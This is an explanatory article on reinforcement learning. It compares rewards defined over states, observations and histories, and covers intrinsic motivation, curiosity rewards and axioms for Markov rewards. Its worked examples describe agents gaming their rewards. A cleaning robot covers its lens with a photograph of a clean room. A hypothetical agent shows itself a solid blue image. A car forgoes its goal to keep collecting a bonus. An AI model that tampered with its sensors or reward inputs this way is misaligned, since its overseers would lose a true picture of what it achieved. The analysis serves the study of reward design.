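# Defining reward over what an agent observes rather than over states of the world

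## What does it mean to compute reward from observations instead of from states?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is a number assigned by a rule called the reward function. This rule usually takes the state of the environment as its input, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the condition of a floor. It can instead use only what has reached the agent through its sensors, with or without a record of the agent's actions. For example, a cleaning robot could be rewarded when the floor is clean, which is a reward on the state, or when its camera shows a clean floor, which is a reward on observations. The difference hardly matters while the camera works and points at the floor, but it begins to matter when the sensors miss part of the world or the robot can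 affect what they pick up.

### The loop of action and observation

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes the interaction of agent and environment as a cycle of discrete time steps. At each step the environment is in some state s from a set S, and the state fully describes the environment at that moment. The agent takes an action a from a set A. It then obtains a reward r, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation o from a set O. An observation is whatever the agent's sensors deliver at that step, and it may leave out much of the state.

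The history h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far, and H is the set of all finite histories. (Some authors begin the history with an observation, so that the agent observes the environment before its first action.) A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward rₜ that is t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

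A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The agent sees the state, and the future depends only on the present state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier states. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. *Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides by Sutton and Barto, defines a POMDP by adding to an MDP a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation after an action. Different states can produce the same observation, so an agent may have to consider its entire history to act optimally (Baisero and Amato, 2022, *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*).

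In a standard POMDP, the reward still depends on the state, even though the agent cannot observe the state directly. Baisero and Amato write the reward function as R: S × A → ℝ, which maps a state and an action to a real number.

Some formalisms leave out states. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines an environment as a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history and the agent's action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also defines the environment as a function of history. Such a framework has no set of states S, so it cannot express a state-based reward.

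### What a reward can be a function of

The table lists the main choices and their types. H_O is the set of all finite sequences of observations, without actions, and Hₘ is the set of histories that run the full m steps.

| What the reward depends on | Type | An example for a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | S × A → ℝ | 1 if the floor is clean, minus a cost for the energy the action uses |
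| Latest observation | O → ℝ | 1 if the current image shows a clean floor |
| Last n observations | Oⁿ → ℝ | 1 if the last n images all show a clean floor |
| Observation-only history | H_O → ℝ | 1 if the image shows a clean floor for the first time |
| Full history of actions and observations | H → ℝ | 1 if the image shows a clean floor and the robot has scrubbed |
| Complete history, valued once | Hₘ → ℝ | 1 for a whole run that ends with a clean image after at most two scrubs |

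The exact definitions vary. François-Lavet and colleagues let the reward also depend on the next state, which gives the type S × A × S → ℝ. Bowling and colleagues use a reward on the most recent observation and action, O × A → ℝ, and call it Markov because it depends only on the most recent step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses r: H × A × O → ℝ, where the inputs are the history so far, the action that follows it and the resulting observation. This is the same as the full-history row, with the newest step written separately.

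Each row of the table, from the latest observation down to the full history, includes the rewards of the row above as special cases, because a function can ignore part of its input. State-based rewards do not fit into this sequence. Two runs can give the agent the same history while the hidden states differ, so a function of the state need not be a function of the history. A reward that depends on the history may also be impossible to compute from the state, because a state describes one moment and may not record what led to it.

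Whether the state records past events depends on how the modeller defines it. In an example from *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent receives reward for sitting on a sofa only if it has been to the toilet first. The paper formally defines reward as a function of state and action, so the hidden state has to record the visit. The same reward can be described as a function of the agent's observation history, where it depends on the order of past observations. One task can therefore have a state-based and a history-based description that give the same rewards.

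The narrowest row is for rewards computed from the latest observation alone. The blog post *against rewards over observations* describes a reward function that returns a wise and moral person's verdict on each image from the agent's camera. Even this person could not say whether an all-black image is good or bad, because too many different situations produce one. The post makes the same objection to rewards over the last n observations, unless n is very large. Its author no longer endorses the post, having come to think it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying goals at all. The point about images still holds, because it concerns only how many states share an observation.

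As a contrast, the post proposes grading "universe-histories", meaning whole courses of the world. The utility function over complete histories in the last row of the table instead assigns one value to the full record of what the agent did and observed. It must therefore give the same value to two courses of the world that differ only in ways the agent never observes.

Adding up the rewards at each step of a run gives a utility over the complete history. In the other direction, Bowling and colleagues start from a utility u defined on histories of every length and define the reward for a new step as the resulting change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h is the history before the step and t is the newest pair of observation and action. This reward generally depends on the whole history, and they note that an agent with bounded memory may be unable to compute it.

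### What a reward depends on and how it reaches the agent

What a reward is a function of is a separate question from whether the agent receives it as a signal or works it out. The two are easy to confuse, partly because of the field's vocabulary. Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards, uses the phrase "received scalar signal". Bowling and colleagues find three readings of that phrase: the number may be present in the agent's observation, the agent may compute it from the observation, or an outside observer may supply it as an extra input. They call the goals subjective in the first two cases and objective in the third, where the preferences belong to a designer whose observations may include more than the agent's.

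Whether a reward depends on the state or the observation is independent of whether it reaches the agent as a signal. A sensor under the floorboards could send the robot a 1 whenever the floor is clean, in which case the reward depends on the state and arrives as a signal. If a person instead watched the robot's camera feed and sent a score for each image, the reward would still arrive as a signal but would depend on the observation. The robot could also score its own images, computing the reward from its observations. (Whether such a reward comes from the agent or from the world depends on where the agent ends.) A reward can also depend on the state without reaching the agent at all. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies POMDPs whose reward the agent need not perceive.

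A common notation makes the questions look like one. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the agent's input at each step is a percept, a pair made up of an observation and a reward. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) leaves rewards out of the history because they can always be included in the observations. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) includes them by setting O = O_env × R, where O_env holds the ordinary observations and R is here the set of possible reward values, which must be finite because O is. Every reward that reaches the agent is then formally a function of the latest observation, since it is the second element of the pair.

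The device is mathematically harmless, but it hides where the reward came from. Suppose the robot receives the floor sensor's signal along with each image. Its reward now has the type O → ℝ, as does a reward computed from the image alone. But if something blocks the camera, only the sensor's signal still responds to the floor. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* avoids the ambiguity by stating that its reward is a function of actions and observations, not a signal that the environment designates as reward, and that the observation may contain such a signal for the function to pick out.

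### A room, a robot and a photograph

*Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* defines a POMDP without a reward function, so one can describe an environment first and attach different rewards to it afterwards. The small example below uses the definitions together to describe a room, then attaches different rewards to it.

In each state, the floor is dirty or clean, and the lens of the robot's camera is open or covered. The floor starts dirty and the lens starts open. The robot takes one of three actions at each of three steps.

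- Wait: nothing changes.
- Scrub: a dirty floor becomes clean with probability 0.5, and a clean floor stays clean.
- Cover: the robot fixes a photograph of a clean room over its lens, where the photograph stays.

After the action takes effect, the robot observes either "dirty" or "clean". The observation matches the floor if the lens is open, but is always "clean" if the photograph covers the lens. Scrubbing still cleans the floor when the lens is covered, but the robot cannot see the result. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is the sum of the three rewards.

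With three actions and two observations, there are six possible pairs at each step and 6³ = 216 sequences of three pairs, of which 46 can occur in this room. Without the actions, those 46 histories reduce to four sequences of observations, because once the robot has seen "clean" it never sees "dirty" again. A reward computed from observations alone can therefore take at most four different values across complete runs.

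Three rewards for the room, each worth 1 or 0 at every step, are:

- State-based: 1 if the floor is clean once the action has taken effect.
- Observation-based: 1 if the latest observation is "clean".
- History-based: 1 if the latest observation is "clean" and the robot has never covered its lens.

The state-based reward depends on the state of the floor, whether or not the robot sees it, while the observation-based reward depends on the image, regardless of what produced it. The history-based reward also depends on the image, but it uses the record of the robot's actions to exclude images that the photograph could have produced. The totals below come from four runs, and in each the robot observes "dirty", "clean", "clean".

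| Actions | Floor after each step | State-based total | Observation-based total | History-based total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub (fails), scrub (works), wait | dirty, clean, clean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrub (fails), scrub (works), cover | dirty, clean, clean | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Wait, cover, scrub (works) | dirty, dirty, clean | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait, cover, scrub (fails) | dirty, dirty, dirty | 0 | 2 | 0 |

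The observation-based total is the same in every run, and no reward computed from observations alone could distinguish these runs, even one that used the full history. A reward that also uses actions can distinguish some of them, but not the bottom two, where the robot's actions and observations are identical but the floor ends up clean in one run and dirty in the other. No reward computed from the history of actions and observations can therefore match the state-based reward in both.

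### What turns on the choice

A robot that has the observation-based or history-based rule can calculate its own reward at every step, but with the state-based rule it may have to guess. In the bottom two runs, it cannot tell whether its last scrub earned 1 or 0, so the most it can do is assign an expected reward of 0.5. Baisero and Amato define a "history reward" as the expected value of R(s, a) given the history, and treat it as the problem's reward function from the agent's perspective. The agent needs probabilities for the hidden states to calculate it.

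The choice also limits which goals a designer can state. "Keep the floor clean, including behind the photograph" requires the state, while "Get a clean image with no more than one scrub" requires the history because this room's state doesn't include the number of scrubs. The history-based reward in the example can be computed from the present state alone. Because the photograph never comes off, the robot receives this reward exactly when the floor is clean and the lens is uncovered. If the robot could take the photograph down, the state would no longer show whether the lens had ever been covered, and the reward would have to be computed from the history.

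Finally, the choice affects what an optimal agent does, meaning one that follows a policy with the highest expected return. The observation-based reward ranks all four runs equally, while the other two rank scrubbing and then waiting above covering the lens and failing to clean. How far this changes behaviour depends on the environment as much as on the reward. *Against rewards over observations* describes a reward that grows with the number of blue pixels in view, which may lead an agent to look at blue objects, or to show itself a solid blue image forever if the world offers some way to do that. In the room, the agent can do something similar with the photograph. Without the cover action, all three rewards would be equal at every step of every run.

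## Is reward produced by the world or by the agent?

In the standard diagram of reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward from the environment. A cleaning robot that scores its own camera images seems not to fit this diagram, because the score comes from a program on the robot's own processor, but whether it fits depends on what "agent" covers.

### Where the agent ends

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto place the reward computation in the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. The notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* give the general rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. The rule applies even though an agent often knows a good deal about how its reward depends on its actions, and even though, according to the notes, animals and machines presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies.

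The rule exists because the reward function defines the task. If the robot's learning algorithm could edit the scoring program, it could make the program return 1 for every image, and the robot would have nothing left to learn. But the rule doesn't stop the robot from changing the program's input by covering its lens with the photograph.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same idea to animals. He treats the reinforcement learning agent as the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, so the rest of the body belongs to the agent's environment. The external environment is the world outside the body, while the internal environment includes the animal's memories, its hormone levels and a "critic", the mechanism that outputs the reward. At each step, the external environment causes sensations, and the internal environment combines them with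 its own condition, such as hunger. The agent receives a state and a reward signal from the internal environment and makes a decision, which the muscles carry out in the outside world.

In this picture, the reward signal arises inside the body. Barto follows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz in calling an external object such as an apple a reward, and the brain's response to it a reward signal. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, states that all reward signals arise inside the agent, where "agent" means the whole animal. This agrees with Sutton and Barto's rule, in which "agent" means only the learning component, because the critic is inside the animal but outside that component.

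The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* treats the two positions as opposed. It argues that no animal has direct access to the world, so the brain must infer rewards from sensory input, as it infers colours. It concludes that the reward mechanism should be part of the agent. Sutton and Barto could accept that the brain infers rewards, because it may do so by a process that its learning system cannot alter. The disagreement matters in practice only when an agent's learning can alter the reward mechanism.

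In most research, the agent cannot produce its own reward. Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that the reward signal usually comes from a function that a person has written, which maps the agent's observations and actions to rewards. If the agent is a robot, the function may run on its processor, but the person decides what the function computes.

### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

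If an animal's own nervous system makes its reward signals, something must have determined which signals it makes. Evolution did this for animals, and a designer does it for a robot. Singh, Lewis and Barto turned the choice into an optimisation problem in 2009, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, develop further. The problem has four ingredients:

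- A fitness function F, which gives one number to the history of an agent's whole life, such as the amount of food it ate.
- A probability distribution P over the environments in which the agent may find itself.
- A learner A, with a particular learning algorithm and particular limits on its memory or planning.
- A set 𝓡 of reward functions that the learner could use, each of which maps features of the history of observations and actions to a number.

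The search takes a reward function r from the set, gives it to the learner and lets the learner live out a life in an environment drawn from P. The learner tries to maximise r, not F. Its life produces a history h, which F then scores. Averaging the scores over many environments gives the expected fitness of r, and the optimal reward function r* is the one with the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max over r ∈ 𝓡 of E[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

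In the conditions on the right, E is an environment, and ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the distribution of histories the learner produces in E with reward r. The set 𝓡 always includes a "fitness-based" reward that rewards fitness directly, for instance 1 for each meal, so by definition the optimal reward does at least as well as the fitness-based one. The experiments test whether any reward does better.

One of them simulates a bird looking for worms in a 3 × 3 grid, where each row is a corridor with a dead end. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird observes its location and whether it is hungry, but it sees the worm only when it reaches the same square. It builds a model of the environment from experience and plans with it, but the model treats each observation as a full state, so the bird cannot take into account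 which corridors it recently found empty. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

r = β_F φ_F + β_c φ_c, with φ_c = 1 − 1/c.

The feature φ_F is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same observed situation. The feature φ_c is therefore 0 if the bird has just taken the action in that situation and close to 1 if it has not done so for a long time. The weights β_F and β_c determine how much each feature counts. The table gives the average number of worms over 200 runs.

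| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that receives reward only for eating does far worse than one that moves at random. Its model wrongly predicts food where the bird has found food before, so the bird gets stuck. With the best reward, the model is just as wrong, but the second feature keeps the bird moving systematically around the grid. This reward is history-based. Even when the grid, the worm and the bird are exactly as they were on an earlier occasion, the same action can earn a different reward because the bird took it more recently.

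Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same kind of bird for 200,000 steps and compared it with a learner that keeps track of the places it has checked since its last meal. The learner that kept track ate 0.115 worms per step, while the simple bird with the best reward ate 0.075. The reward made up for much, but not all, of what the simple bird lacked.

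The best reward can differ from fitness because the learner is limited. A learner that could find the best policy for any reward would find the fittest policy if given fitness as its reward. A limited learner with the same reward may settle on a poor policy, and a different reward may lead it to a better one. Sorg and colleagues tested this by varying how many steps ahead the bird could plan, in a version where it always sees the worm. From some positions, the bird must plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. With no planning, it acts randomly whatever its reward, and with eight steps or more, the fitness-based reward works perfectly. At depths in between, the best internal reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

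Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels about human preferences. A person who fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would leave the most descendants by valuing only descendants. Without that understanding, people leave more descendants if they have evolved to value intermediate things such as eating and sex.

The best reward for a limited learner does not have to depend on history. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent finds food in two boxes in the corners of a 6 × 6 grid. It must open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it does in that time can raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave 0.5 or 0.3 when the agent had just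 eaten, −0.01 when it was hungry and a box was half-open, and −0.05 when it was hungry and neither box was. The small difference between the two penalties makes the agent play with the empty boxes, so it has learned the way to them by the time food appears. This reward depends only on the agent's hunger and the current condition of the boxes, both of which are part of the state.

These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose features that they expected to help. They could also simulate each agent's whole life many times and score it, which a designer cannot always do. Sorg and colleagues did include one task they had not built, in which a jointed arm must swing its tip above a line. They added a reward for the height of the tip, which is also a function of the state, and it helped at every setting of the learner's representation except the coarsest.

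### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

In psychology, a person or animal is intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake. Singh and colleagues trace the term to a 1950 paper by Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without getting food or any other prize. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so.

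In machine learning, "intrinsic" can also suggest a reward that the agent computes itself, which is a different meaning. The brain computes a reward signal for food as well as for play, and Barto points out that each depends on conditions inside and outside the body. The food signal varies with hunger, and the monkey's interest depends on the puzzle in front of it. So an internally computed reward can be for anything, including things that psychologists call extrinsic.

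Another proposal, based on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of drives, is that intrinsic rewards are learned. Exploring becomes rewarding because it has led to food or safety in the past. Barto and colleagues reject this because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the association. A learned reward also weakens unless the animal keeps experiencing it together with the original one, whereas exploration stays rewarding without that pairing. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, by how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproduction. Childhood play contributes less directly than sex, but both are only predictors of reproductive success.

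*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as extrinsic if it is a fixed function of state and action, r(s, a), and intrinsic if it also depends on the agent's policy π. One such intrinsic reward is −log π(a|s), which is high when the agent takes an action it rarely takes in that state. Under this definition, the reward for playing with boxes is extrinsic, although Singh and colleagues present it as an example of an emerging intrinsic reward.

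Moreno-Bote and colleagues add that the agent can change the nature of an intrinsic reward, because it can change its own policy. This is consistent with Sutton and Barto's rule, because the agent still has no control over the reward formula. For example, the agent can lower the reward for an action by repeating it until it becomes a habit, but it cannot change the formula to reward habits more.

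### Formulas for curiosity and control

The table lists four rewards that researchers have used to make agents explore or gain control over their surroundings. Here hₜ is the history up to step t, p(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ) is the probability the agent assigned to its latest observation before seeing it, and mₜ is the agent's predictive model after step t. L(m) is the error of a model m on fixed data, ν is a possible environment, and w(ν|h) is the probability the agent assigns to ν after history h.

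| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | −log p(oₜ \| hₜ₋₁, aₜ) |
| Learning progress | L(mₜ₋₁) − L(mₜ) |
| Information gain | Σ_ν w(ν\|hₜ) log [w(ν\|hₜ) / w(ν\|hₜ₋₁)] |
| Empowerment over n steps | max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(a₁…aₙ ; sₜ₊ₙ \| sₜ) |

Prediction error is high when the agent observes something it considered improbable. Learning progress measures how much the latest update improved the model. Barto and colleagues attribute this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in the early 1990s that an agent should receive reward for improving its predictions rather than for making correct ones.

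Information gain measures how far the latest step has moved the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. It is the basis of Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is to find out how their environment works. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) uses a closely related measure, the fall in the entropy, or uncertainty, of the agent's beliefs. The two measures are equal on average when outcomes are weighted by how likely the agent believes them to be. They can differ at a single step because a surprising observation can make the agent more uncertain, while information gain, the sum in the table, is never negative.

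The first three rewards depend on a model or beliefs the agent has formed from its history, so the same event in the same state can earn a high reward the first time and almost none the hundredth time. Lidayan and colleagues note that the sum of such a reward and an ordinary task reward is generally not a valid reward function for an MDP.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate history-based exploration with an environment that has only one state and 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 when pulled. A reward defined on the state alone would be the same at every step, and a reward defined on the state and action would be the same for a given lever whether or not the agent had already tried it. They instead gave their learner a bonus calculated from the number of different levers it had tried so far. This learner tried more levers than one without the bonus and still settled on the lever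 that gave the reward of 10.

Empowerment is based on mutual information, which here measures how much the agent's choice of actions determines which state it ends up in. Over one step, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of actions if each action leads to a different state with certainty, and zero if all actions lead to the same state. Given the true transition probabilities, empowerment is a function of the present state, but an agent that has to learn those probabilities can only estimate it from its history.

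One can also measure empowerment over the agent's next observations instead of the next states, and the answer may change. Suppose the robot from the previous section has its lens uncovered and the floor is clean. In one step it can either cover the lens or leave it uncovered, so its empowerment over states is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Its next observation will be "clean" whatever it does, so its empowerment over observations is 0. The robot can compute both numbers internally from the same model, but they measure control over different things.

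Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat several theories of this kind as variations of one objective, in which the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

H(π(·|s)) + α H(p(·|s, a)).

The first term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and the second is the entropy of the next state. A negative α approximates empowerment, because it favours predictable results. A large positive α approximates information gain if s describes what the agent knows. In a simulation with a four-legged robot called Ant, an agent that maximised this kind of diversity walked, jumped, turned and rotated, while an agent rewarded for its speed to the right only ran to the right.

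Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat diverse behaviour as the fixed objective and food as a means of keeping it going. In their account, the body and the limits of the brain determine which behaviour this objective can produce. The simulated Ant cannot fly, for example, and it must avoid falling on its torso because that ends the run. They suggest that thirst and pain warn animals of similar end points. Singh and colleagues give the reverse explanation, in which curiosity serves fitness and the limits of the learner affect which reward is best. The simulation shows that an objective of diverse behaviour is enough to produce varied behaviour, but not that animals have this objective. Moreno-Bote and colleagues also review experiments that come closer to evidence about animals, in which monkeys gave up some reward for information that could not change the outcome.

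### The noisy television

Suppose a television in the robot's room switches among eight channels at random. No model can predict the next channel, so the prediction error stays high, and an agent that seeks prediction error may watch forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Lidayan and colleagues also mention the opposite failure, in which an agent rewarded for accurate predictions sits in front of a blank wall.

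The formulas give different results here. Suppose the robot starts with two hypotheses, each with probability 0.5: the television is stuck on channel 1, or it picks one of the eight channels at random at every step. The first image is from channel 5. The robot had assigned this a probability of 0.5 × 1/8 = 1/16, so its prediction error is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. It now knows that the channels are random, so every later image has a probability of 1/8 and an error of 3 bits.

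| Reward, in bits | First image | Each later image |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain | 1 | 0 |

Learning progress at the first image is the old model's error on that image minus the new model's error, 4 − 3 = 1. Information gain is log₂(1/0.5) = 1, because the probability of the correct hypothesis has risen from 0.5 to 1. After the first image, the robot has nothing more to learn from the television, so both rewards drop to zero, as they would in front of a blank wall.

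This answer works only if the agent can recognise randomness. Moreno-Bote and colleagues say the noisy television is also a problem for information gain when the viewer does not know that there is nothing to learn. If the robot instead believed that the channels followed some fixed list, with every possible list equally probable, each image would rule out seven-eighths of the remaining lists. The robot would gain 3 bits of information from each image and keep watching.

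Lidayan and colleagues propose a repair that does not rely on the agent's beliefs about the television. They give the exploration reward the form

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁),

where φ, the potential, measures how desirable a history is. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so the agent earns nothing extra by repeating itself. They split curiosity into two such rewards. One attracts the agent to unfamiliar states, using the error of a model that stays fixed during each run. The other uses the best accuracy the agent's learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. Watching television cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely, and by an earlier theorem of Ng and colleagues, the first reward cannot make staying there the best policy.

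A test of the general approach used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A learner that received a bonus for its present distance from the bottom learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When the bonus instead came from a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far, the learner learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus. The greatest distance so far depends on the car's history and can't be determined from its present position and speed.

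They want an exploration reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues argue that a limited learner may need a reward that changes the best policy, because it cannot find that policy anyway. Their bird has to explore throughout its life because the worm keeps moving. A potential that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually stop rising, so it could not keep rewarding the bird for new exploration.

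For some learners, the best reward penalises prediction errors. Sorg and colleagues placed an agent in a grid with a dark room in the middle, where its sensor could not distinguish two locations. When rewarded only for eating, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward they found had a large negative weight on model error, which led the agent to take the longer route around the room. It then ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. The agent's movements were also partly random, but this added little to the penalty, which used a running average of errors in both directions. These errors tend to cancel out when the model has the right probabilities.

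*Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* raises a different objection to curiosity based on surprise, which is that people can stay curious about things they predict well. The night sky is among the most predictable things people see, yet it has occupied scientists for thousands of years. The post imagines a stone that produces a steady stream of blood that never stops. After a day or two, an agent could predict the stream perfectly and would lose interest, while a scientist would grow more puzzled. Rewarding learning progress does not answer this objection if progress means only better prediction of what the agent sees next. Rewarding information gain might, if the agent's hypotheses included different explanations of the same stream and some experiment could distinguish them.

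### Does a reward computed inside have to concern observations?

There are two gaps in the argument that reward should be a function of observations because an animal's brain computes reward from the signals that reach it.

First, a signal can reach the body's reward mechanism without reaching its learning component. Suppose the robot's battery gauge is connected only to the circuit that computes reward. The circuit gives a high reward when the battery is full, and the learning algorithm receives this reward but no reading from the gauge. The robot computes the reward internally, but the reward depends on a state hidden from its learning algorithm. The same may be true of an animal whose reward signals depend on its blood sugar, if its learning system has no other access to it. A reward computed inside the organism is a function of the learner's own history only if the reward mechanism uses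 no information that the learner lacks.

Second, even a reward computed entirely from the learner's history may describe the state of the world. Suppose two programs run on the cleaning robot, and both compute reward from its history. One returns the observation-based reward from the previous section, and the other returns the expected value of the state-based reward, given the history. After the robot waits, covers its lens and scrubs once, the first returns 1 and the second 0.5. The first counts clean images, while the second estimates the state of the floor, and a person who looked at the floor could find that the estimate was too high or too low. Moreno-Bote and colleagues similarly describe rewards and goals as internal to the agent but able to represent external reality, perhaps with distortions.

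The optimal reward problem uses separate functions for internal reward and fitness. The learner has to be able to compute its internal reward, but fitness only has to be something that evolution or a designer can apply. In the experiments, fitness is the number of meals, which the agent happens to observe. In nature, it depends on descendants that an animal may never meet. Likewise, a designer who could see the whole simulated room could choose the robot's reward by how clean the entire floor was, including the part the camera never showed.

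A defender of the argument could reply that only the internal reward drives learning. Whatever evolution or the designer selected for, the learner looks for histories that score well, so its goal is about histories. This correctly describes what the learner maximises, but the agent's goal could be either that quantity or the condition that the quantity estimates, and where the reward is computed doesn't settle which. Where it is computed does matter when a robot gets no signal from outside, because its designer must then choose a reward that can be computed from what the robot has observed and done. Both programs for the cleaning robot meet this requirement.

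## Which goals about experience can be written as a reward at each step?

Suppose a designer wants the cleaning robot to see a clean room exactly once. A reward computed from only the latest image cannot express this goal, because a second clean image should count against the robot but may look just like the first. The robot needs some memory of what it has already seen. Other goals have no matching reward, however much the robot remembers. Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions for when a goal has a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

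### Goals as preferences over histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference over finite histories. Actions can have random results, so the preference must also rank probability distributions over histories, such as an equal chance of "dirty, clean" and "dirty, dirty". The goal does not mention the environment, which only determines which distributions the robot can bring about. The preference must therefore rank even "clean, dirty", a history that cannot occur in the room from the first section. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that if an agent receives only a stream of observations, whatever it wants must take the form of steering that stream.

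A preference over histories also gives a preference over policies. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some history length onwards, the agent always weakly prefers the distribution of histories the first policy produces. A policy can therefore do worse at short lengths and still count as better. If the strict preference between two policies' distributions keeps switching as the length grows, neither policy counts as better. Abel and Ho call this a natural reading of what it means to prefer a policy, but only one of several.

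For an objective goal, the preference ranks the designer's histories instead of the agent's. If the designer sees the full state and the agent's action at every step, the same theorem gives a reward of type S × A → ℝ, which is state-based. The theorem establishes which preferences over a stream of experience have a Markov reward, whether the stream is the agent's or the designer's, so it gives no reason to prefer observations over states.

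### Four axioms and a utility

The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. A, B and C are distributions over histories, and pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

- Completeness: for any A and B, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
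- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u over histories whose expected value ranks distributions in the same order as the preference does. Adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the order unchanged, so a utility of 7 means nothing on its own. Abel and Ho compare rewards to words and preferences over policies to what the words mean, so two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies in the same order.

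As the first section explained, such a utility gives each step a reward equal to the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h). For the goal of seeing a clean room exactly once, let u be 1 for histories with exactly one clean image and 0 for all others. The first clean image then earns 1, the second earns −1 and later ones earn 0. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the four axioms are therefore enough for the reward hypothesis, and Bowling and colleagues say it then holds trivially. A Markov reward requires more than these four axioms.

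### The fifth axiom

Write t·h for the history that begins with step t and continues with h. Each step t has its own discount γ(t), between 0 and 1. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, states that for all A, B and t, the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

k(t·A) + (1 − k)B ~ k(t·B) + (1 − k)A, with k = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

When γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are coin tosses between A and B, with the extra step t placed in front of one of them. The agent must not mind which of the two comes with the extra step. For other values of γ(t), the axiom is easier to read in terms of utilities. Taking the expected utility of each side and rearranging gives

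u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step before A and B may shrink or remove the difference between them, but cannot reverse it. What has already happened may therefore make the agent indifferent between two continuations, but never reverses which one it prefers.

The theorem follows in a few lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Replacing A with a history h and B with the empty history gives

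u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a sum of rewards, r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, in which each reward depends on one step. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a preference has a Markov reward and discount of this kind if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. The preference determines the discount. The agent maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards if γ is 1 everywhere, and the usual discounted return if γ is a constant below 1.

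### Two goals that pass and one that fails

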